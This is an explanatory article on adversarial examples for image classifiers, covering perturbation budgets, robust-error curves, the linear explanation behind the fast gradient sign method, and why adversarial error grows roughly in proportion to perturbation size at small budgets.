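# How adversarial error grows with perturbation size: the fragility of undefended networks and the contest between attacks and defences

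## Perturbation budgets and the curve of error against them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using constants, called weights, that are learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The alteration, or perturbation, can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers plot how often a network fails against how large a perturbation the attacker may use. For an undefended network, meaning one trained only on ordinary pictures, the curve climbs steeply.

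For each picture, a network computes a raw score per class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest logit. An attacker has to close the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits. Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the correct class has by far the highest logit and high when another class beats it. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it changes with each quantity it depends on. Engineers train a network by using the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, then changes the pixels accordingly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step of the full allowed size, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many small steps.

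### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attackers evaded spam filters and malware detectors well before anyone tried to fool deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, points out that several problems and solutions from before 2014 reappeared in later work on deep learning.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to alter inputs to small neural networks and support vector machines. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7", although it only weakly resembled one. Their main test used malware in PDF files, in which the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. They plotted the share of malicious files that the detector missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0,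 which gives the ordinary miss rate, to 50. With five to ten additions, almost every file got past the linear classifier.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, labelled all the altered pictures in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion on AlexNet over 64 pictures was 0.0065 of the full brightness range, or about 1.7 levels out of 255.

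One small digit classifier got every training image wrong after adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 of the full pixel range, but random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, so size alone did not explain the failures. Szegedy and colleagues also found that 20% of the examples they made for a somewhat larger digit network fooled the small one. A fair share of examples carried over to networks trained on entirely different images, so the perturbations were not an accident of one training run.

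### The max-norm and the customary budgets

To compare attacks, researchers need one number for the size of a perturbation. For images, they usually use the max-norm, or L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation that changes four values by +3, −5, 0 and +5 levels has a max-norm of 5. A limit on the max-norm is called a budget and written ε (epsilon). Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Some papers use a brightness scale from 0 to 1, where the same budget is about 0.031, and others write ε = 8.

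Perturbation size can also be measured with other norms, such as the Euclidean norm, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing every pixel by a given amount produces a much larger norm than changing one pixel by that amount. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that a max-norm limit allows every perturbation allowed by a Euclidean limit of the same numerical value, and more, so the max-norm error is always at least as high.

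Three collections of pictures recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Values per picture | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, 28×28 pixels, ten classes | 784 | 0.3 of the full range (76.5/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, ten classes | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | More than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, often resized to 224×224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 |

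In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested their networks at the first two of these budgets. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still used both as reference points.

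Little justification has been given for the exact values. Croce and colleagues describe them as thresholds from earlier work, small enough that the true label of a picture should stay the same. A change of 8/255 could meet that standard and still be visible. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no paper that gave reasons for the particular numbers. The large gap between MNIST and the other datasets does make sense, because people can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

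### The error curve as a distribution of distances

A network's clean error is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels wrongly. Its robust error at budget ε is the share of test pictures for which at least one perturbation within the budget (including no change) leads to a wrong label. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error. The adversarial error, the part that the attack adds, is the robust error minus the clean error.

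Each test picture also has a minimum adversarial distance d, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network's answer wrong. A picture that the network already gets wrong has d = 0. A picture counts towards the robust error at budget ε exactly when its distance is no larger than ε, so

R(ε) = (number of test pictures with d ≤ ε) / (number of test pictures).

In statistics, this curve is the cumulative distribution of the distances. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) calls the curve measured with a given attack an "error curve". Other papers show the same information by plotting robust accuracy, which falls as the budget grows.

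For example, a network might misclassify one of five test pictures before any perturbation, while the other four have distances of 0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.5 levels out of 255. (Fractions of a level are possible because researchers feed the network real numbers; an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store them.) At budget zero the robust error is 20%, which is the clean error. It rises to 40% at 0.3/255 and 60% at 0.6/255, and is still 60% at 1/255 because no other picture has a distance in that range. It then reaches 80% at 1.1/255 and 100% at 2.5/255. At 1/255 the adversarial error is 60% − 20% = 40%. Some papers leave out the picture that was wrong to begin with and report that the attack succeeded on two pictures out of four, or 50%, so readers comparing papers need to check what each figure counts. Göpfert and colleagues define another variant, which counts every picture whose predicted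 label changes within the budget, whether or not the original prediction was right. This variant starts at zero and can exceed the adversarial error.

Error can never fall as the budget grows, because a perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255. If a measured curve dips, the attack is faulty, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for dips. With a budget of half the full pixel range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square. The network must give that square a single label, so on ten equally common classes its robust error is at least 90%, whatever the defence.

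Two common summaries of robustness can be read from this curve. The robust error is its height at a chosen budget, and the median distance is the budget at which it crosses 50%, 0.6/255 in the example. The mean distance is the area between the curve and the 100% line: (0 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.1 + 2.5)/5 = 0.9 levels. The curve is steep wherever many pictures have nearly the same distance, so explaining why an undefended network's error rises sharply at small budgets means explaining why so many pictures lie so close to a wrong answer. Risse and colleagues attacked a small undefended CIFAR-10 network and measured a robust error of 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, so nearly every picture in the test set was within four brightness levels of a mistake.

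Comparing two networks at a single budget can mislead. In the same experiments, one defended network had a lower error than a rival at 1/255 (38% against 43%) but a much higher error at 8/255 (92% against 73%). Risse and colleagues examined 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues found that all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking when they changed the budget from the customary one.

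### Why the true curve lies between two measured ones

Nobody can draw the true curve for a large network, because that would require the exact distance of every test picture. Even if pixel values could move only by whole levels, a budget of 1/255 on one CIFAR-10 picture would allow up to 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits. Some methods avoid trying every variant, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the network grows.

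Researchers can bound the true distance by attacking the network. If an attack finds a perturbation of 1.4 levels that fools the network, the true distance is 1.4 or less. If it finds nothing, the picture may be safe or the search may have been poor. Attacks therefore overestimate distances and underestimate robust error. A proof of robustness, or certificate, errs in the other direction. It shows that no perturbation up to some size can change the right answer, so the true distance is larger than that size. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that such proofs tend to be cautious because, to keep the calculation manageable, they cover every output the network could produce from a permitted picture and also some it could not. If one of those impossible outputs is a wrong answer, the proof fails even though the picture is safe.

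Here are the same five pictures with invented results for an attack and a proof method, in levels out of 255.

| Picture | True distance | Smallest perturbation the attack found | Largest size proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already wrong) | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Error at 1/255 | 60% | at least 40% | at most 80% |

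At 1/255 the attack succeeds only on pictures 1 and 2, so the robust error is at least 40%. The proof method certifies only picture 5, so the certified accuracy is 20% and the robust error is at most 80%. The true robust error is 60%, and a better attack or a tighter proof would narrow the gap between the bounds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) and *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) both report such a pair of bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, under the name "adversarial error" or "adversarial error rate". As Carlini and colleagues stress, a proof covers only the test pictures it was run on, not new ones.

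The lower bound can be far below the true error. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than support vector machines, because the networks' output was almost flat over large regions and gradient descent stalled there after a few steps. Once the attackers added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack evaded the same networks far more often. Since attacks fail on different pictures, Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest perturbation found for each picture, which can only bring the measured curve closer to the true one.

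### What the attacker knows

Robust error counts every picture for which a damaging perturbation exists, whether or not a given attacker could find it. The best estimate therefore comes from the attacker with the most information, and the standard assumption is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network, its weights and its defence. Carlini and colleagues trace this assumption to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A network that withstands white-box attacks also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

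Keeping a classifier's details secret also protects it less than one might expect. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker only 100 sample files and the target's labels for them. The attacker used these to train a substitute classifier and attacked that instead. With the basic attack, the resulting files evaded the target almost as often as when the attacker had full knowledge. The difference can be larger on images. Mądry and colleagues attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 50% when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only to 64% when the gradients came from a separately trained copy. So for at least 14% of the test images, the less informed attack missed a perturbation within the budget that would have caused an error.

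## Why tiny changes to every pixel add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks respond to small changes in an almost linear way. This is enough to make them fragile, they argued, because an attacker can make thousands of tiny changes that all push the answer in the same direction. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

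### The linear argument

The simplest case is a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding a perturbation η to the picture changes the score by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Under a max-norm budget of ε, no term can be larger than ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches this limit by brightening every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and darkening every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Changing one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others, so every term can be at its limit at once. The worst perturbation is therefore ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

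ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For example, with weights of 2, −1 and 3 and a budget of 0.1, the score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of every change.

If the weights have average size m, the total is εmn. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, that is about 96m.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255. Some of these changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n coin flips, counted as +1 or −1, is typically about √n away from zero. If all the weights have size m, the noise therefore moves the score by about εm√n, which is about 1.7m on CIFAR-10. The attack moves the score √n times as far, so its advantage over noise grows with the size of the picture.

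| Input | Values (n) | Attack at 8/255 | Random signs at 8/255 | Ratio (√n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 25m | 0.9m | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 96m | 1.7m | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4,722m | 12m | 388 |

To have the same effect as the attack on CIFAR-10, the noise would have to change each value by about 443 levels, which is more than the whole brightness range. An attacker could match the noise's effect by changing each value by only 0.14 levels.

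The ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is largest when all the weights are equal in size. It is about 44 on CIFAR-10 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and 1 if only one pixel has a non-zero weight.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights that multiply the pixels. Close to a given picture x, however, its loss J is roughly linear:

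J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The second term has the same form as before, with g in place of w, so the same reasoning gives the perturbation that raises the loss most:

η = ε·sign(g).

This is FGSM. It needs only one gradient, which the standard training software already computes, so it is very cheap.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range (64/255), at which people can still read the digits. With all ten digits and the same budget, the error was 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deep network, which gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. A perturbation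 of about one brightness level changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that deep networks are close to linear. They had reason to expect this, since engineers choose components that behave linearly to make networks easier to train. In slides for a talk, Goodfellow (2017) called modern networks "very (piecewise) linear".

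### Why networks tolerate random noise

The coin-flip calculation would explain why a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a faint attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the difference between the two in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a small network on each pair. For every picture, they moved along the gradient until the network's label changed and recorded the Euclidean length of that perturbation. On each picture where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to a fixed multiple of that length.

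The journal version (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives median results for nine of these pairs. The attack worked on 90% of test pictures. Of those, only 0.17% changed label under any of the 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the attack's length and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, where pictures have 49 times as many values, random noise ten times as long as the attack fooled two standard networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable pictures.

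Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for the simplest geometry. Suppose a picture lies at Euclidean distance D from a flat boundary between two classes, and someone adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius L, where L is at least D. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½(1 − D²/L²)^(n/2).

The chance shrinks exponentially with n because noise spreads its length over all n directions, and only about L/√n of it typically points towards or away from the boundary. With 3,072 values and L = 10D, the bound is about one in ten million. At that rate, 2,000 tries would fool about 0.02% of the pictures, far below the measured 41%. Assuming a flat boundary therefore predicts the right direction of the effect but exaggerates its size. This may be because the single-gradient attack overestimated D or because real boundaries curve.

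The same reasoning explains why training on noisy pictures is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, and FGSM still caused error rates of 86% to 90%. Sutton and colleagues found that training with noise had little effect on how many CIFAR-10 pictures they could attack, and that strong noise made the networks less accurate on ordinary pictures.

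### Whether larger pictures make networks more fragile

By the formula εmn, fragility grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if the weights stay the same size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. Engineers start training from random weights, which they make smaller when a unit has more inputs, typically about 1/√n, so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. With m = 1/√n, the attack moves the score by ε√n. At ε = 8/255, this is 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 12 on an ImageNet picture, whereas random noise moves the score by about 0.03 on both.

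Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this to deep networks using a general rule about small perturbations. If the attacker's budget limits the p-norm of the perturbation to ε, the loss can rise by about ε times the q-norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is its own dual, and the dual of the max-norm is the sum of absolute values (q = 1), as in the linear argument.

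They then proved that this sum grows in proportion to √n in a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the network uses ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and that each unit blocks half its inputs independently of the weights. It does not cover residual networks, a common design in which layers add their input to their output.

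The theorem does not apply to trained networks, because their weights are no longer random, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested them experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. The sum of absolute gradients still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became easier to fool, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same. A 12-class set of real photographs, shrunk to several sizes, showed much the same dependence on image size.

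Copying pixels adds no information. A network could average the copies and keep the same answers and the same sum of absolute weights, so the extra fragility comes from training, not from the pictures. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on attacked pictures, fragility depended less on picture size and eventually stopped depending on it. Accuracy hardly changed at first, but it had begun to fall by the time the dependence was nearly gone.

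Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected to the original argument. They noted that the score of an ordinary picture is also a sum of n terms. If it grows as fast as the attack's effect, the attacker gains nothing from extra pixels. For a linear classifier, the smallest max-norm perturbation that changes the answer is

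d = |score| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

ignoring the limits on pixel values. More pixels make the classifier more fragile only if the bottom of this fraction grows faster than the top. With random weights it does, because a picture's own terms mostly cancel and the attack's terms do not. If training lines the weights up with real differences between the classes, the two can grow together.

Tanay and Griffin gave an example of the second case. They trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s at 28×28 pixels, then another on the same digits enlarged to 200×200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both work out to a typical change per pixel of about 0.16 of the brightness range, so having 51 times as many pixels barely affected how much each pixel had to change. The perturbations were easy to see and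 looked like a faint blend of a 3 and a 7, unlike the noise-like patterns that fool deep networks.

In another example, the left half of every picture was random noise and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker had to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which a person would notice immediately. So a linear response alone does not make a classifier fragile.

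These results are compatible with those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin used strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and this penalty is lowest when the network spreads the weight evenly across copied pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong enough regularisation removes the effect of picture size. The linear argument correctly gives the attack's effect on the score, but how close ordinary pictures lie to a boundary also depends on what the network has learned, which geometric and feature-based theories address.

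### How far networks behave linearly

A ReLU network is exactly linear only within small regions of the space of possible pictures, and its slope changes when a perturbation switches a unit on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a step along the FGSM direction crosses many such regions, more than a random step does, and concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that some adversarial examples break local linearity and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. But the number of regions crossed does not show how wrong the linear approximation is, because the slope may change very little from one region to the next.

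Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured the error directly in image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a later step such as classification. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet pictures by increasing amounts and recorded when the encoder's output first departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in squared length or in average direction. They measured perturbation size as the root-mean-square change in brightness levels. This equals the max-norm for an FGSM step, which changes every value equally, but for random perturbations the largest single change is typically about five times the root-mean-square.

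The encoders responded linearly only to very small changes. Along random directions, the median departure from linearity came at between 0.05 and 0.31 levels in the seven main encoders, mostly below the 0.29-level error from storing a picture in 8 bits. Along each encoder's most sensitive direction, the departure came even earlier, and in four encoders it came at or below 0.0066 levels, the smallest change tested. So the linear approximation has usually broken down well before the perturbation reaches a budget of 1/255, or one level.

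Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the prediction failed differently for the two kinds of perturbation. Along the most sensitive direction, a change of about 1.2 levels moved the output at most 18% as far as predicted. Along random directions, the output at first moved further than predicted, peaking at 1.1 to 2.8 times the predicted distance. Both errors make the gap between attacks and noise smaller than predicted. The second may also help explain why random noise fooled the CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues more often than a flat boundary would allow, although Szymkowiak and colleagues studied different networks.

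The gradient still points in the right direction. ODIN, a method for spotting pictures unlike those a network was trained on, takes one step along the sign of a gradient, as FGSM does. With a step of 0.357 levels, the quantity it tries to change moved in the predicted direction on at least 97.8% of pictures, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways and found that the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how often an attack of 1.3 levels succeeded. Training on attacked pictures mainly seems to shrink the gradient. In one family of networks trained this way, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear range hardly changed, while the predicted squared response to random perturbations fell by a factor of about 1,700.

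An attacker can correct for the curvature by recomputing the gradient along the way. DeepFool does this by repeatedly stepping to where the boundary would be if the network were linear. If that approximation were exact, the first step would always succeed. On four ImageNet classifiers, the first step typically moved the score difference 66% to 94% of the way to zero, but it changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of pictures. DeepFool typically needed one step when the first step stayed within the linear range, and three or four when the first step was more than ten times too long for that range.

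## Small budgets: error grows almost in proportion to perturbation size

The gradient shows how fast a perturbation moves a network's scores, but not how many pictures will fail at a given budget. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, counted the failures at very small budgets, many of them well below one brightness level. In every network they tried, the adversarial error closely followed a power law:

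adversarial error ≈ A·ε^B.

The exponent B determines how fast the error grows with the budget. Doubling the budget multiplies the error by 2^B, so the error doubles when B = 1 and quadruples when B = 2. The constant A sets the level of the error and differs from network to network. For most attacks B was close to 1, so the error grew almost in proportion to perturbation size.

### The measured exponents

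Cubuk and colleagues first used FGSM on ImageNet classifiers: several versions of Inception and ResNet, NASNet-A, and two Inception-type networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training data includes images altered by an attack. For perturbations below 0.2/255, B was between 0.9 and 1.1 for all of them.

They then looked for networks that might break the pattern. They generated thousands of random designs for MNIST, with up to four hidden layers and between 30 and 2,000 units per layer, along with simple convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture. They also shuffled the labels of the MNIST digits and trained a network until it had memorised the whole training set. This network had learned nothing that would help it classify new digits, but its error on the training pictures still grew as perturbation size to the power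 of 1.2.

| Networks | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Random designs on MNIST | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Three-layer network on MNIST | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Same network | Euclidean version of FGSM | 1.1 |
| Same network | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
| Network trained on shuffled MNIST labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| ImageNet classifiers | One step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
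| MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | One step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The last two rows come from an attack that, like FGSM, takes a single step along the sign of a gradient. The step is meant to make the network choose the class it ranks last. The error it caused also followed a power law but grew roughly with the square of the budget, so the exponent depends on the attack as well as on the network.

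At 0.2/255, FGSM already added 10 to 25 percentage points of error on the ImageNet networks. Adversarial training gave no appreciable protection at this size. NASNet-A, which had no defence but the best clean accuracy, did better than both adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were much more robust at larger budgets, so the curves cross, as Scionis and colleagues warn can happen. Both networks had trained on one-step attacks, and later adversarial training has had a larger effect on the start of the curve.

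### Where the straight line has to end

If B is exactly 1, an error of 10 to 25 points at 0.2/255 means that the error rises by 50 to 125 points per brightness level. It cannot rise at that rate for long, because an attack can only spoil correct answers, so the adversarial error cannot exceed the clean accuracy. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) gives a clean accuracy of 76% for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. The error would reach that limit at about 0.6 levels at the faster rate and about 1.5 levels at the slower one. With an exponent of 0.9 instead of 1, the slower case would reach it at about 1.9 levels.

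So if the trend continues, the error has to saturate by about 1/255 to 2/255. This range is an extrapolation, since Cubuk and colleagues fitted the ImageNet curves only below 0.2/255, and growth could slow before the error reaches its ceiling. With FGSM, growth does slow, and the error levels off at larger budgets. PGD comes closer to the extrapolation, reducing the accuracy of the same ResNet-50 to 0.00% at 4/255.

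### From a perturbation to a tie between two logits

Cubuk and colleagues explained the exponent by working out how large a perturbation each image can withstand. They used the Euclidean version of FGSM, which moves along the gradient instead of its sign. This version simplifies the algebra and barely changes the exponent.

The first step is the linear response of the logits. Let J be the table of rates at which each logit changes with each pixel value, and let δ be the list of rates at which the loss changes with each logit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Jδ. The attack moves a distance ε in that direction, so for small ε the logits h become

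h(x′) ≈ h(x) + εΓ(x), with Γ(x) = JᵀJδ / ‖Jδ‖₂.

The vertical bars stand for Euclidean length. Each entry Γᵢ is the speed at which the attack moves logit i. The max-norm version of the attack uses sign(Jδ) instead of Jδ/‖Jδ‖₂.

Now rank the logits of a picture from the largest, h₁, to the smallest, and write Δ₁ⱼ = h₁ − hⱼ for the gap between the first and the j-th. The attack closes this gap at the speed Γⱼ − Γ₁. The two logits cross at

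ε̂ⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ / (Γⱼ − Γ₁).

The network changes its answer at the smallest of these positive thresholds. Suppose the logits are 9, 7 and 2, and the attack lowers the first by 3 per brightness level while raising the second by 2 and the third by 4. The gap between the first and the second is 2 and shrinks by 5 per level, so they cross at 0.4 levels. The gap between the first and the third is 7 and shrinks by 7 per level, so they would cross at 1 level. The network therefore switches to the second class at 0.4 levels.

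On the MNIST test set, the thresholds predicted this way were close to the actual ones for images that needed only a small perturbation to be misclassified. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks below 50/255, the second-ranked logit was the first to overtake the top one, so Cubuk and colleagues ignored the lower-ranked logits.

The speeds Γ are different for every picture and hard to analyse. Cubuk and colleagues replaced them with their averages over the dataset, a simplification that physicists call a mean-field approximation. If G is the average speed at which the top two logits approach each other, the threshold becomes

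ε̂ ≈ Δ₁₂ / G.

The estimates remained strongly correlated with the actual thresholds. If we also assume that the network classifies every clean picture correctly, its error at budget ε is the share of pictures with a logit gap of at most Gε. The error curve then has the same shape as the cumulative distribution of the logit gap, and only pictures with nearly tied logits contribute to the error at small budgets.

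### How often the top two logits nearly tie

Cubuk and colleagues calculated the distribution of the gap by treating the N logits of a picture as independent random draws from one distribution. Let P be the density of that distribution, meaning the probability per unit of logit value, and F(r) the chance that a single draw falls below r. For the largest logit to have the value r₁ and the j-th largest the value r, three things have to happen:

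- One draw lands at r₁ and another at r, which contributes P(r₁)P(r).
- Exactly j − 2 draws land between them, which contributes [F(r₁) − F(r)]^(j−2).
- The remaining N − j draws land below r, which contributes F(r)^(N−j).

Multiplying these factors, along with the number of ways to assign the draws to their places, gives the joint density of the two logits. When the gap Δ = r₁ − r is small, F(r₁) − F(r) is about ΔP(r). Summing over all values of r then gives

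density of the gap Δ₁ⱼ ≈ C·Δ^(j−2), where C = N(N−1)·binom(N−2, j−2)·∫F(r)^(N−j) P(r)^j dr.

For the top two logits, j = 2, so the power of Δ is zero and the density tends to a constant C, rather than to zero, as the gap shrinks. A very small gap between the first and third logits is much rarer, because two draws have to land in the same narrow interval below the largest.

For example, if ten logits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the constant C is 10 for the top two logits and 90 for the first and third.

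| Gap of at most | First and second logits | First and third logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% of draws | 0.4% of draws |
| 0.02 | 18.3% of draws | 1.6% of draws |

Doubling the allowed gap almost doubles the first share and almost quadruples the second.

If the density of the gap is about C near zero, the share of pictures with a gap between 0 and Gε is about C·Gε. The error is therefore proportional to ε, with B = 1 and A = C·G. If the density instead rose from zero with slope C, the share would be ½C(Gε)² and the error would grow with the square of ε.

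Real networks matched the prediction best for the top two logits. In every network and dataset that Cubuk and colleagues examined, the density of the gap between these logits followed a power of about zero near a tie. For lower-ranked logits the power was positive and rose with the rank, as predicted, but for the lowest ranks it was usually not a whole number. They suspected that correlations between the logits caused this discrepancy.

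The formula does not explain the exponents of 1.8 to 2.5 for the attack towards the least likely class. Any wrong answer counts as an error, and another class may reach the top before the least likely one does. If only the last of ten classes counted, the share of failures would grow as ε⁹. The direction of the attack plausibly explains why the exponent is above 1. To make the least likely class more probable, the gradient pushes every other logit down roughly in proportion to the probability of its class. When the top two classes are nearly tied, their probabilities are nearly equal, so both logits fall together and the gap hardly closes. Nearly tied pictures are therefore hard to flip with this attack, although they are the easiest to flip with FGSM.

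### How much the exponent proves

The exponent depends little on two assumptions in the derivation that look doubtful. The first is that the logits are independent draws from one distribution, when in fact training raises the correct logit above the others. The second is that an attack closes the gap at the same speed for every image, when in fact the speed varies.

The top two logits don't need to be independent. Their gap has a non-zero density at zero whenever their joint density is smooth and positive where they are equal. If each picture has its own speed, the error at small budgets is still proportional to ε, but G becomes the average speed among nearly tied pictures. Using the average over the whole dataset instead affects A but leaves B at 1.

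The linear response also matters less than it seems. In the ImageNet encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues studied, the linear range often ended below 0.2 levels, so a linear prediction for an individual picture may be poor within the range where Cubuk and colleagues fitted their power law. As ε shrinks, however, only pictures with ever smaller thresholds fail, and the linear approximation is best for those.

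The same exponent follows without reference to logits. Let f(d) be the density of minimum adversarial distances among correctly classified pictures, as a share of all pictures. The adversarial error at budget ε is the area under f between 0 and ε. If f is continuous and positive at zero, this area is about f(0)·ε for small ε. Almost any smooth distribution of distances with some pictures right next to the boundary would give B = 1, so an exponent near 1 is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

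The local exponent at any point on the curve equals the density at ε divided by the average density between 0 and ε. An exponent of 1.3, as for PGD on MNIST, means the density at ε is 30% higher than the average below it, while an exponent of 0.9 means it is 10% lower.

Mathematicians have described f(0) geometrically. For classifiers with two classes, *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) expresses the robust error as the clean error plus the share of data that is correctly classified but lies within ε of the decision boundary. This data forms a thin strip along both sides of the boundary. Halving ε halves the width of the strip and, if the data is spread smoothly, the amount of data inside it.

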